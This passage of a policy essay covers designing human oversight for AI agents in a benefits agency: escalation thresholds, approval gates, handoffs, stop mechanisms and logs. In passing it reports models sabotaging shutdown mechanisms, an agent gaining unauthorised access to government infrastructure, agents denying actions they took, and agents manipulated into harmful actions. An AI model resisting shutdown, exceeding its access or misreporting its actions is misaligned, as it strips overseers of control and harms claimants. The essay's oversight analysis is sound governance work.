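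Two claimants who report the same change could also be treated differently because one reported it in a quiet week. A threshold that moves with the queue may be acceptable for small adjustments that the agency can easily reverse. It should not apply to suspensions, requests for a person or messages that suggest danger, because a busy office does not make any of those less serious.

### The San Francisco power cut

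A real surge of this kind hit Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go and wait for the reply.

This worked for several hours. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that some traffic lights were out by noon and that its cars were having no notable trouble with them. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above normal and replies slowed. Some cars stood at dark intersections, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

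Most of the automated decisions seem to have gone well. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a "concentrated spike" in requests created the backlog. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks during its early deployment, when they suited its small fleet, and was now adjusting them to its current scale.

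Waymo counted 829 vehicles in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of those stops, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, staff or emergency workers moved it. The total includes cars held up by traffic as well as cars stopped at dark traffic lights, so it doesn't show how many were waiting for a remote worker.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that the city identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent most of the two hours and 36 minutes on hold.

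Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that Waymo's San Francisco outage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for federal rules requiring backup remote operations in a catastrophic failure.

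Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so cars there ask for confirmation less often. The company argued that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's rulemaking. SFMTA disagreed and asked for mandatory emergency plans that grow with fleet size. After further gridlock involving Waymo cars on 4 July 2026, San Francisco's mayor called for statewide standards for major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026).

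The benefits agency could face the same problem if a housing database began supplying wrong addresses. Thousands of reports would conflict with the database at once, and the protocol would send all of them to caseworkers. An equivalent of Waymo's blackout marker would let one official tell the agent to ignore the database until someone repairs it. This would clear the queue quickly, but if the official was wrong about the database, the mistake would affect all of those cases.

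Outsiders cannot easily judge whether Waymo had enough people. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 remote assistance workers were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is one worker for every 43 vehicles, but readers can't tell whether that is enough unless they know how often vehicles send requests for help. Senator Markey's office asked seven companies, including Waymo, how often this happens, and none disclosed the answer, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). A public body buying an agent needs to know how often it will escalate to a human before it can plan its staffing.

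### Who should set the threshold

Some officials see human review mainly as a limit on what automation can do. Ankur Saini, a technology chief at the US Department of Transportation, works with a unit that handles about 500,000 inspections a year of road haulage and bus companies. In FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop*, he said that the most ambitious uses of AI require taking people out of the loop, because otherwise "your human will always be your limiting factor". He added that agencies could start by handing benign decisions to AI.

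He is right that review capacity limits how much an agency can check, but the agency decides how much capacity to pay for. If the benefits agency escalates 20% of reports instead of 5%, it spends another $150,000 a month and prevents another 420 errors, at a cost of about $357 per error prevented. By stopping at 11 caseworkers, it decides in effect that preventing a wrong decision is worth less than $357. A manager who sets the threshold to fit last year's headcount makes the same judgement without stating it.

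The threshold also affects which claimants bear the errors. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested how accuracy changes for different groups when a system declines to answer its least confident cases. Average accuracy improved on all five datasets, but the groups with the lowest accuracy often gained little. When a system judging whether one sentence follows from another declined half the cases, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75% on the worst group and from 77% to 95% on the next-worst. In a test with photographs of celebrities, accuracy on the worst group fell as the system declined more cases, because the system was often most confident about that group when it was wrong.

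These were image and text classifiers, trained on data chosen because it contained misleading patterns, so a benefits agent may not behave the same way. If it did, an agency could easily miss the problem. If the agent is overconfident about self-employed claimants, a stricter threshold will mostly help other claimants. Jones and colleagues found that declining cases improved accuracy for every group when they first trained the system to be about equally accurate across groups. That method requires a group label for each training example. An agency can at least break down the errors in its random sample by type of claimant, though comparing small groups would require a sample much larger than 500.

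The developer's default is therefore a poor way to settle the threshold. The developer can report how many errors remain at each setting and must make the setting adjustable, but it does not pay the caseworkers or answer to the claimants. A named agency official responsible for both the staffing budget and the quality of decisions should set the threshold. That official should record the expected number of errors, the number of caseworkers and what happens in a surge, including who may change the threshold and for how long.

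Letting the agency choose the threshold has a weakness too, because the agency saves money on every caseworker it does not hire, while claimants bear most of the harm from the errors those caseworkers would have caught. An agency under pressure to cut costs will be tempted to undervalue that harm. This is a good reason for legislation to set fixed minimums for the most serious actions and let the agency choose the threshold for the rest.

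## Building the controls into the system

An official can set a threshold or require approval for suspensions only if the software has those settings. The table lists eight controls that a developer would have to supply if the law required configurable controls, a requirement discussed in the next section. The entries apply to the invented benefits agency.

| Control | What it does | What the agency sets | What can go wrong without it |
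|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions for each action | Limits what the agent can read, draft or change | Whether each action is allowed, forbidden or needs approval | An agent bought to update addresses can also stop payments |
| Approval gate | Holds an action until a caseworker consents | Which actions wait, and who may approve them | A claimant's payment stops before anyone has looked at her case |
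| Adjustable threshold | Escalates cases with low confidence scores | The score, for each type of case | The supplier's default determines how many errors reach claimants |
| Pause and resume | Saves a waiting case and continues it later | How long a saved case stays valid | The claimant has to start again |
| Handoff | Gives a caseworker the case and its history | Which team gets it and what they see | The caseworker repeats the agent's work |
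| Default when nobody answers | Ends or redirects a wait | A time limit and an outcome for each action | A case sits in an unread inbox for weeks |
| Stop | Halts the agent or one kind of action | Who may halt it and who may restart it | Errors continue while staff look for someone who can halt it |
| The agency's own log | Records actions, triggers and approvals | What it records and for how long | The agency has only the supplier's account of what happened |

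Agent platforms, which system developers use to build agents, already provide some of these controls. In 2026, documentation from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft described permissions, approval gates, pausing and handoff. The system developer still has to connect these features to the agency's systems and decide what happens when a caseworker doesn't reply.

### Permissions and approval gates

Safin and Balta sort what an agent can do into five levels. An agent at the lowest level works only with the text someone gives it. A third-level agent can read outside records but not change them. A fourth-level agent can make changes that are easy to reverse, such as adding a pending case note, and a fifth-level agent can make changes that are hard to undo, such as payments. Reversibility depends on the action itself, so a caseworker's approval doesn't make a payment any easier to recover. The benefits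 agency could let its agent read the housing record and draft a suspension, but not put the suspension into effect.

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes the approval gate in the company's kit for building agents. The developer marks a tool as needing approval. When the agent tries to use it, the software records a request instead of running the tool, then waits for an approval or a rejection. According to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, the developer can also write a rule that checks each request, so a gate could apply to payment reductions but not increases. The same rule could include a confidence threshold, provided the developer supplies a confidence score and lets the agency change the threshold.

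Anthropic's *Permission policies* describes three settings for a tool: run it automatically, always ask first, or let Anthropic's server decide whether to run the request, refuse it or pause for approval. The last setting would be a poor choice for suspensions, because Anthropic's server would decide which ones a caseworker sees. The policies also cover only tools that Anthropic's servers run. If the agency connects its payment system through a custom tool, which runs in the customer's own application, the system developer has to build the approval gate.

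OpenAI's automatic checks can miss actions too. Checks on incoming requests run only for the first agent in a chain, and checks on the final answer run only for the agent that produces it. If the first agent passes a claimant's report to a second agent that handles payments, both checks may miss the request to change her payment. OpenAI advises developers to put the check next to the tool that carries out the action, as the benefits agency does by having its payment system block unapproved suspensions.

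An approval can also cover more than the caseworker intended. OpenAI lets the application mark a tool as approved for the rest of a run (one continuous piece of work by the agent). A careless approval affects only one claimant if each run handles a single case, but it could approve every suspension among 100 reports if the agent works through them all in one run. A single approval can also cover several steps when an agent operates a computer by moving the pointer and clicking. The approval screen should therefore list every action the caseworker is about to authorise, and an approval for a suspension should apply to only one claimant.

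### Pausing a case

A caseworker may need three days to reach a claimant by phone, so an agent may have to wait that long for an answer. OpenAI lets an application save a paused run in a database, shut down, and later continue from the same point. AG-UI is a protocol that connects agents to the applications people use, and its *Interrupts* documentation describes a standard way to pause and resume. The agent's run ends with a request for input, and the application starts a new run that carries the answer. A common format like this could make it easier for an agency to keep its approval screens when it changes supplier.

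The agent may change while a case waits. If the supplier installs a new version over the weekend, a case saved on Friday may not resume correctly on Monday. OpenAI recommends that developers who expect long waits store a version number with each saved case and keep the old version of the software running alongside the new one. This is extra work for the system developer, and an agency that never asks whether it has been done may find out that it hasn't only when cases fail to resume.

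The facts can also change. The claimant's partner might move back in before the caseworker approves an increase based on his absence. The agent should therefore check the file again before acting on an approval, and return the case to the caseworker if anything relevant has changed.

### When nobody answers

In Anthropic's system, a session that needs approval waits indefinitely for a reply. This prevents the agent from acting without consent, but a claimant's case could wait for as long as the caseworker is on sick leave.

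For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to "fail closed", meaning block the action, if a review times out or the reviewer becomes unavailable. It leaves developers to build this safeguard themselves. Failing closed is a good default for suspending a benefit, because the claimant keeps her payment, but a bad one for raising a payment, because it withholds money the claimant is due.

The safe default therefore depends on the action. The benefits agency's protocol already continues a payment while a proposed suspension awaits review. If a caseworker has not reviewed a proposed increase within two working days, the system could send it to a second team and alert a manager. If that team misses its deadline, the agency could make a provisional payment, having decided in advance whether the claimant must repay it if the increase was wrong. In every case, the system should tell the claimant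 that her report is awaiting review and how to reach someone.

### What the caseworker sees

Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a product for building agents, can pass the full conversation history and all relevant stored details, such as a case number, to a member of staff. If the organisation uses a connected customer-service system, the employee sees an alert, reads the history and continues the conversation. For other systems, Microsoft's *Configure handoff to any generic engagement hub* tells the organisation to build a custom adapter. An agency with its own casework software may well need an adapter and should budget for building it.

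A full conversation history may be a poor handoff. In the case of the partner who may have moved out, the caseworker who takes over needs to know which trigger fired, which two addresses conflict and how old each record is. She also needs to know what the agent proposed, what it has already done, and whether the payment is still running. If she has to find all this in a long transcript, she may miss something or just accept the agent's proposal.

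Handing over everything also exposes private information. In September 2026, Reuters reported that Meta was testing a "human concierge" for its personal AI agent, Muse, in which human contractors made phone calls that Muse could not complete. According to Shivam's *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous*, one employee warned colleagues that Meta was "one bug away from unnecessary information being leaked to human callers". Another reported that a contractor had made a racist reference during a call. Meta said that employee feedback had been overwhelmingly positive and that it would use the test to add privacy protections before a public release. Meta had a practical reason to use people, as a vice-president reported that the human callers succeeded 95% to 98% of the time, more often than Muse alone.

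A benefits file can contain far more sensitive information than an appointment request. If a claimant has left a violent partner, a caseworker reviewing the partner's file should not see her new address. McMullen argues that most decisions require only one fact, and that a system can often check proof of that fact without copying the record.

This works well for checking that someone is old enough for a benefit, but less well when records conflict, because the caseworker has to examine the evidence behind each one. The agency could first show her the disputed facts, their sources and the proposed action, then let her open other parts of the file she is authorized to see, while recording what she opens. A contractor who only makes calls should see much less.

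Pausing a case can also create another copy of the claimant's data. OpenAI warns that a saved run includes information from the application, and advises developers not to put secrets in it unless they intend to store them there. The agency should decide who can read these saved cases, and should delete them once the caseworker has finished.

### Six places to halt an agent

Some errors affect too many cases for caseworkers to correct one at a time, so the agency also needs a way to stop the agent. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) identifies six sites where someone can halt a running agent. Different organisations usually control these sites, and halting the agent at any one of them can leave part of the system running.

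| Site | Who typically controls it | What a halt does | What may continue or remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Model developer | Prevents further output | Instructions that the model has already issued |
| Connections to tools and services | Deployer | Cuts the agent off from a tool | The program may try again or use another tool |
| The server running the agent's program | Deployer or cloud company | Shuts the program down | The program can start again on another server |
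| The servers running the model | Model developer | Stops the model answering requests | The program keeps running, with requests to tools already sent |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Withholds access to computing hardware | Existing processors, since export controls govern buying them, not running them |
| The power supply | Electricity company or data centre | Cuts the power | Effects on other systems, while logs may be damaged |

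Perez adds that OpenAI agents in a July 2026 test communicated through a shared software store, where someone could also have intervened. An agency that runs several agents should know how they exchange information.

The benefits agency can act fastest by cutting the model's access to tools. Conventional software carries out the model's requests, so if the agency revokes that software's access to the payment system, payment requests fail whatever the model writes. To stop everything, the agency also has to revoke access to letters and case records. It should also be able to block only suspensions, so that address changes can continue.

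The stop should not depend on the agent's cooperation. Perez cites experiments in which some leading models, trying to finish a task, sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, even after explicit instructions to allow shutdown. He cautions that the situations were artificial and that the results do not show how common such behaviour is. He also describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave a stranger its administrative privileges after he changed his display name to match the owner's. A separate system should therefore check who is ordering a stop before carrying it out.

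Some evidence suggests that the means of stopping agents are often missing. Perez had two language models independently classify reports of harm from an incident database. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept for analysis, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible but none occurred, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means. In cases such as fraud and biased risk scoring, by contrast, nobody had clear legal authority to intervene. These are reported harms, so the 80% figure does not describe AI systems in general.

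Halting an agent also does not undo what it has done. The messages it sent, payments it placed and records it changed all remain, and some pending actions may still go ahead. Suppose the benefits agent wrongly reduces 400 payments before an official revokes its access at 3 pm. This prevents further errors, but if the payment system sends money overnight, the 400 claimants will still receive too little.

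The agency therefore needs a way to hold changes that have not yet taken effect, and a record of each payment's previous amount so that staff can restore it. If letters have already gone out, staff have to send corrections. Mark-Alexandre Doumba, Gabon's digital economy minister, says in *The currency of the future is trust* (WAM, the United Arab Emirates' state news agency, 2026) that developers should design the ability to reverse an agent's actions into the system from the start.

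### Logs the agency holds

To find those 400 payments, the agency needs a complete list of what the agent did. An incident in Australia shows the risk of relying on a supplier for this. According to McMullen, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access in June 2026 to infrastructure behind a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the country's benefits agency. The agency learned of this in September, when OpenAI notified it. McMullen argues that governments need records they hold themselves, signed at each step so that an auditor can verify them without relying on the agent or its supplier. (An agency could build such a log without buying from her company.)

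The most reliable log entries come from the systems that receive the agent's requests. The payment system can record a request to reduce a payment, the previous amount, and the caseworker who approved the change. The agent's account is less reliable because agents in Liu and colleagues' tests sometimes took an action and then denied it.

The log should also cover cases the agent did not escalate. For each one, it should record the confidence score, the threshold in force that day, the triggers the software checked and the version of the agent. Without these details, an auditor who finds a wrong decision cannot tell whether the protocol failed to require escalation or the software failed to follow it.

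### Fixed minimums and configurable settings

The benefits agency has good reasons to change some settings. It may want a stricter threshold for self-employed claimants after finding errors in their cases, or a different team to take escalations over a holiday. But if every control is configurable, a manager with a long queue can turn off the approval requirement for suspensions.

Anthropic's kit for building agents has a mode that bypasses ordinary permission checks, but rules that forbid a tool or require confirmation still apply in that mode. This protects against someone choosing a permissive mode by mistake, but not against a developer or deployer who can edit the rules. The supplier or another government body therefore has to control the part of the configuration that holds the fixed minimums.

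Controls that the agency cannot adjust can also cause harm. Suppose local law requires a benefits agency to pay emergency grants within 24 hours and allows it to do so automatically. If the supplier has built in a mandatory human approval step for every payment above $500, a claimant who applies for a larger grant on Saturday may wait until Monday. The agency would then break the law because of a safeguard designed for another country or another kind of payment.

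Narrow minimums make such conflicts less likely. The rule "No suspension takes effect without approval from an authorised caseworker" protects the claimant and leaves the agency free to choose the team, the software screen and the working hours. A rule that a supervisor must approve every payment within one day is much more likely to clash with local practice. For the benefits agency, reasonable minimums would be caseworker approval for suspensions, a working route to a person, a ban on treating silence as approval, a stop mechanism outside the agent's control, and a log that the agency holds. The agency could then choose its own thresholds, routes and time limits, and require more approvals if it has the staff.

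Even narrow minimums will sometimes conflict with an unforeseen but lawful practice. The agency should then be able to apply for an exception from a body that does not gain from shorter queues. The application should state the legal basis for the exception and when it would end. For changes to ordinary settings, the agency could require one official to propose the change and a second to approve it. In both cases, the log should show who made the change and when.

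### A shared government layer

A government could build some of these controls once and require every agency's AI agents to connect to them. The United Arab Emirates has started to do this with its control tower, the logging system that every federal AI agent must connect to. The country's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, confirmed the requirement at a World Economic Forum meeting in October 2026, WAM reports. Continuous audits check that agents stay within their authority, according to Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*.

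Al Olama compared the planned permissions for agents to those in banks, where different employees have authority over different transactions and one checks another's work. The government is also developing FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies can build agents. Al Olama said the risk of a mistake was too high to consider using AI in about 30% of government services. He called any effect on a person's livelihood a "red line", which seems to rule out letting an agent suspend income support on its own.

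Neither WAM nor Gulf News reports that the control tower can halt an agent or pass a case to an official. According to Khaleej Times' *AI agents could be tricked into accessing sensitive UAE government data* (2026), Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement is bringing more than 50 government entities under a separate system of shared protections, including monitoring, limits on what models do and the ability to shut a model down.

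With a shared layer, a small agency gets a log and a set of permissions without negotiating them with each supplier, and auditors can compare agents across the government. But a fault in the layer could affect every agency at once, and a central log of what agents read and did would attract attackers.

Monitoring is also less effective against actions that look legitimate. Najyb Al Maskari, who runs government cybersecurity operations at the Abu Dhabi department, told Khaleej Times that the biggest danger is an attacker manipulating an agent into doing something that appears authorised. A log would record such an action accurately but wouldn't prevent it. An approval gate gives a caseworker who knows the case a chance to notice the problem, though she may also miss it.

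A shared central layer can block a request to suspend a payment, but the product can save the case, explain the conflict to a caseworker and continue after her decision only if the developer has built those functions. The layer also cannot determine which housing records the benefits agency considers reliable. A government that builds one therefore still needs developers to provide pausing and handoff, and agencies to choose what triggers escalation and to staff the review queue.

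## Dividing the duties between developer and deployer

Suppose the benefits agency's AI agent suspends 60 payments over a weekend without human approval, and caseworkers later find that 20 of the suspensions were wrong. The supplier had built an approval gate for suspensions but delivered it switched off so that each customer could decide whether to use it. The agency's staff assumed it was on. Neither side broke a rule, because no rule made either of them responsible for checking the setting.

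A law could put the main duty on the developer or the agency, or split the work so that the developer supplies the controls and the agency sets and staffs them. The legislature could also set the most important escalation triggers itself. Splitting the work suits most tasks, but the legislature needs to set the triggers that protect people's rights. A law that binds only the agency may leave it without the controls it needs.

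### What the developer knows and can build

Each agency sees only its own cases, but a supplier sees its agent fail in many places. If the agent misreads reports from self-employed claimants at one agency, it probably misreads them elsewhere too, and the supplier can warn every customer and fix the fault once. Agencies also usually can't retrain the model, whereas Trinh and colleagues showed that developers can train a model to ask for help more usefully.

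It is also cheaper for the supplier to build controls once than for each agency to build its own. In a hypothetical example, 50 benefits agencies use the same agent. The supplier spends $600,000 on an approval gate, a way to pause cases and a handoff screen, and each agency spends $30,000 connecting them to its own systems. The total is $2.1 million, or $42,000 per agency. If each agency instead spent $200,000 building its own controls around a product that wasn't designed for them, the total would be $10 million. A small agency might be unable to build them at all, because it has no engineers and cannot change the supplier's code.

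*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reports that economic studies of AI liability tend to find that developers can prevent harm at the lowest cost. Operators can also help, but less so as the system becomes more autonomous or as the developer's knowledge advantage over them grows. This supports a heavier duty on developers, although the paper is about catastrophes. But a benefits agency can prevent a wrongful suspension of benefits however autonomous its AI agent is, because the agency controls the payment system and employs the caseworkers.

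A company that makes a general-purpose model can object that it cannot foresee every use. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) supports this objection with an experiment in which an agent's good results among the developer's own staff did not carry over to other users. Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending machine business, which lost money. Some months later, with better models and oversight tools, the agent did much better in Anthropic's own offices. The same system then gave away a PlayStation 5, ordered live fish and lost over $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters.

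But building an approval gate for purchases did not require anyone to foresee the fish, because a gate that holds tool requests works the same way whatever the tool does. The objection therefore counts against requiring a model developer to predict every dangerous case, but much less against requiring developers to supply general controls. A model developer could reasonably be required to report the failures it has found and give notice when it changes the model. A system developer that sells its agent for benefits work knows the agent will affect payments, so it can be required to supply a gate for them. An agency that builds its own agent from a general-purpose kit takes on the system developer's duties.

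Developers are less suited to choosing what the gate should hold. They often don't know the local law. In the case of the emergency grants, for example, a built-in approval step would delay payment past a legal deadline. Developers may also have a commercial reason to make the agent escalate too little. If a supplier advertises how many cases its agent completes alone, every case that reaches a caseworker makes the product look worse.

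### The agency that answers for the result

In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Wang (2026) argues that final authority over an important action should normally rest with the "consequence-bearer", the organisation that authorises the action and must answer for it if it goes wrong. He warns that leaving such decisions to the developers of the most capable models would give them "authority without consequence".

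In one of his examples, an agent sends a document to an outside firm. The model developer can block obviously unsafe transfers, but it doesn't know whether the organisation has approved this recipient or whether the account is personal. Similarly, whether a benefits agent should give a housing record more weight than a claimant's own statement depends on the agency's rules and on how reliable that record has been, so testing the model can't settle it.

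Wang considers the main objections to leaving organisations in charge of oversight. One is that they vary in competence, so some may oversee their systems well and others badly. He replies that developers can supply minimum safeguards, but that a uniform rule still can't determine whether a particular transfer was properly authorised. Another objection is that developers may know about failures their customers can't see. Wang thinks developers should therefore disclose more, but that this doesn't justify giving them the decision. He accepts that developers should decide whether to release a dangerous capability, because they see the evidence of danger first. His position is therefore fairly close to splitting the duties between developer and deployer.

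Wang also has an interest in promoting Proof-Carrying Agent Actions, a framework he introduced in earlier work. It keeps the approval and evidence for each action in one record that an organisation can take with it when it changes supplier. He acknowledges that his closeness to the framework may bias him. He compares the two approaches on six criteria and rates deployer control higher on all but one, early sight of dangerous capabilities. Someone who gave more weight to that criterion, or to consistency between organisations, could reach a different conclusion.

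The argument is weaker for a public body than for the businesses that Wang mostly has in mind. A bank whose agent makes bad transfers loses money and customers, but a benefits agency that wrongly suspends a payment saves money until someone complains, and the claimant can't go to a competitor. She bears most of the consequences and has no control over the settings. The agency still has a better claim than its supplier to choose the triggers, because it has the legal power to decide the case and must answer to courts and auditors. But this doesn't show that the agency should choose all of them alone.

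Wang also cites an IBM survey in which two-thirds of chief information and technology officers were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. He takes this as a reason to give deployers more authority. It is at least as good a reason to require developers to supply controls, because an agency with full legal authority over a system that has no approval gate is still accountable for a system it does not fully control.

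### Choices for the legislature

Whether the state may stop someone's income before a person has reviewed the case is a political question. A software company has no mandate to decide it, and an agency manager with a long queue has an incentive to skip the review. On this view, a legislature should set the escalation triggers that protect people's rights, after a public debate open to claimants and their advocates.

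Rules made by the executive branch can also disappear quickly. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, describe a 2024 US federal memorandum that told agencies to give people notice of AI use, a way to opt out, human review and appeal. Its replacement in April 2025 kept appeal and human oversight but dropped notice and the opt-out. Statutes are usually harder to reverse, but legislatures can replace them too, as Colorado did with its AI Act in May 2026.

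Gaikwad and colleagues also distinguish an agency's duty from a right that a person can invoke. North Carolina's framework for responsible AI use directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but states that it creates no enforceable right. If an agency fails to give notice, its superiors can object, but the affected person cannot use the framework to enforce the requirement. A legislature that requires a caseworker to approve suspensions should therefore also specify a remedy for claimants when the agency skips that step, such as restoring the payment until someone reviews the case.

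Passing a rule doesn't guarantee that anyone follows it. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review of public records that verified implementation of fewer than 40% of 45 federal AI requirements. Some agencies may have complied without leaving a public record, but a legislature that wants a working approval gate should at least require evidence that one exists.

A legislature may also require human approval for too much. Ankur Saini, the US Department of Transportation technology chief who called people the "limiting factor", has a serious argument here. His department oversees an industry with around 7 million drivers, and FedScoop reports that the department expects that many fraudulent carriers are escaping inspection. An agent could start an inspection by asking a carrier for documents. If an official had to approve every such request, unsafe carriers would stay on the road longer, and the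 delay could harm people.

Other officials at the same conference were more cautious. Melody Bell of the Department of Energy said her office would never take people "out of the equation", and Tiffany Swygert of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services said the agency's work was too complex to replace people. These views conflict less with Saini's than they seem to, because he was proposing to hand over "benign" decisions and said the government still had to be able to explain its decisions. A request for documents is benign if nothing happens automatically when the carrier doesn't reply, but a person should review the case before a carrier loses its permission to operate for not replying.

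The review workload depends mostly on how many actions the law covers. If the benefits agent proposes to suspend payments in 1% of its 100,000 monthly reports, reviewing those 1,000 cases for 15 minutes each would take 250 hours, slightly more than two caseworkers can do in a month. Spending 15 minutes on every report would take 209 caseworkers. Saini's objection is therefore decisive against a law that requires approval for every action, but weak against one that requires it only for suspensions.

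### The cheapest way to prevent each failure

Economists who study accidents would assign duties of this kind by looking for the *least-cost avoider*, whoever can prevent a given harm most cheaply. This test follows from Guido Calabresi's proposal, as described by Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998), that accident law should, apart from doing justice, minimise the total cost of accidents, which includes the harm, the cost of preventing it and the cost of running the legal system. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) uses this idea to argue for a form of strict liability, under which someone pays for harm even if they were not careless.

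The older test for carelessness comes from the American judge Learned Hand. Someone is negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose burden (*B*) is less than the probability of the accident (*P*) multiplied by the loss (*L*), or **B < P × L**. The rule given earlier for escalating a case has the same form, since it compares the burden of a review with the harm it is likely to prevent.

The developer and the agency know different parts of that rule, p × r × H > c. The developer can estimate *p*, the chance that the agent is wrong, from tests and other customers' results, although the agency has to check the estimate against its own caseload. The agency knows *c*, the cost of a review, and can measure *r*, the share of wrong decisions that its caseworkers correct. Neither has special authority over *H*, the harm that a wrong decision does to a claimant, which is a reason for the legislature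 to fix the triggers for the most serious harms.

The test assigns some tasks to the developer and others to the deployer, so a law that makes one party responsible for all "human oversight" will give some tasks to the wrong party. The table applies the test to the benefits agency.

| Task | Who should have the main duty | Why | What others must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers that protect rights | Legislature | One public decision covers every agency and claimant | Agencies report where the rule causes harmful delay |
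| Other triggers | Agency | It knows its records, claimants and local rules | The developer lists known failures and everything the agent can do |
| Mechanism for escalation | System developer | It can build the controls once for all customers | The agency connects them to its systems and tests them |
| Thresholds | Agency | It knows what reviews cost and how many errors they correct | The developer reports error rates at each setting |
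| Staffing | Agency | It can give caseworkers authority to decide | The developer estimates how many cases will escalate |
| Logs | Developer for producing the records, agency for keeping them | Only the developer can expose the agent's scores and versions, and the agency needs its own copy | The payment system records each request separately |
| Notice to claimants | Agency | It already writes to them and knows how they can reach staff | The developer provides a place for the notice in the agent's chat or letters |

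The duty to staff human review is the easiest to assign, and it should fall to the agency that deploys the system. A supplier could perhaps hire reviewers more cheaply, but if those reviewers had no authority over claimants' cases, the agency would be paying for reviews that could not change the outcome.

It is less clear who should set thresholds, because a supplier could easily set one for all 50 agencies. In the earlier example, where a review cost $10, the right threshold was a 2.9% chance of error. If another agency's reviews cost $25 and everything else is the same, its threshold should be about 7.1%. A single setting would be wrong for at least one of the two agencies, and they might not notice.

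The agency should tell a claimant that an AI agent is handling her report and when the report is awaiting review. It can do both easily, but it can describe the agent accurately only if the developer explains what the agent does.

*The Economics of Strict Liability* summarises an objection to this test by Professor Rizzo, who thought the cheaper avoider of a cost was hard to identify when technological change is uncertain. He considered efficiency an impossible goal for accident law and preferred strict liability for its certainty. His objection applies fairly well to AI agents. Today an agency might detect distressed claimants best by training its telephone staff, but within a year a better model could let the developer do it more cheaply. Responsibility for staffing and keeping logs is unlikely to shift that quickly, because it depends on legal authority and on who needs the evidence. A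 statute could fix those duties and leave the faster-changing ones to rules that a regulator reviews every couple of years.

The test also does not determine who should make a political choice. A supplier could write a list of rights-protecting triggers much faster and more cheaply than a legislature could, but it would still be the wrong party to do it.

### When a rule binds only one party

A legislature that regulates only the agency could require a caseworker's approval for suspensions and let the agency obtain whatever software that takes. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use a mathematical model to suggest why this approach could go wrong.

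The model has two firms. A model developer makes a general-purpose system and brings it to some level of safety, s₀. An application developer then adapts the system for a particular use and raises its safety to s₁. The two firms share the revenue. In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds, and the model developer receives a share δ of the revenue. Their profits are:

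**Model developer: δs₁ − s₀²**

**Application developer: (1 − δ)s₁ − (s₁ − s₀)²**

If the two firms share the revenue equally, each adds safety until a little more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. Each stops at 0.25, so the finished product reaches 0.5 without any regulation.

Now a regulator requires the application developer, but not the model developer, to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49. The model developer can stop contributing to safety. The application developer will still do all the work to reach 0.49, because it makes a tiny profit by doing so and none if it abandons the product. The final product is slightly less safe than it was without the rule. The table compares this rule with a law that requires at least 0.5 from the model developer and a final level of 1 from the application developer.

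| | No rule | Minimum of 0.49 for the application developer only | Minimums for both firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety added by model developer | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Safety added by application developer | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| Final safety | 0.5 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Model developer's profit | 0.188 | 0.245 | 0.25 |
| Application developer's profit | 0.188 | 0.005 | 0.25 |

In this example, safety falls only slightly, but a lot of work shifts from one firm to the other. Laufer and colleagues proved that, in every game of this simple type where the firms share revenue, some weak minimum imposed only on the application developer lowers safety, though a minimum at or above the unregulated level cannot. They also proved that suitable minimums for both firms, slightly above what each would do anyway, raise safety and leave both firms better off.

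The firms don't reach the better result on their own because neither can trust the other to keep to it. Once the model developer has paid for its share of the safety work, the application developer earns more by cutting its own share. A legal minimum for each firm prevents this. Laufer and colleagues also solved 49,686 games in which the firms chose performance as well as safety. Safety again fell when a weak rule applied mainly to the application developer, and the rules that served both firms best put roughly equal demands on each.

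The result applies only partly to public services, because the model includes no public body. The application developer in the model is a company that adapts the system and shares the revenue, so it corresponds to the system developer. The most direct lesson is that a law aimed only at system developers could let model developers do less.

Unlike either firm, an agency pays for the product and can refuse to buy it. If several suppliers compete and buyers can tell which controls work, a rule that binds only agencies could push suppliers to build better controls. But a small agency with only one realistic supplier lacks that leverage. The supplier could leave out the approval gate and perhaps sell it as an expensive extra, knowing that the law requires the agency to have one.

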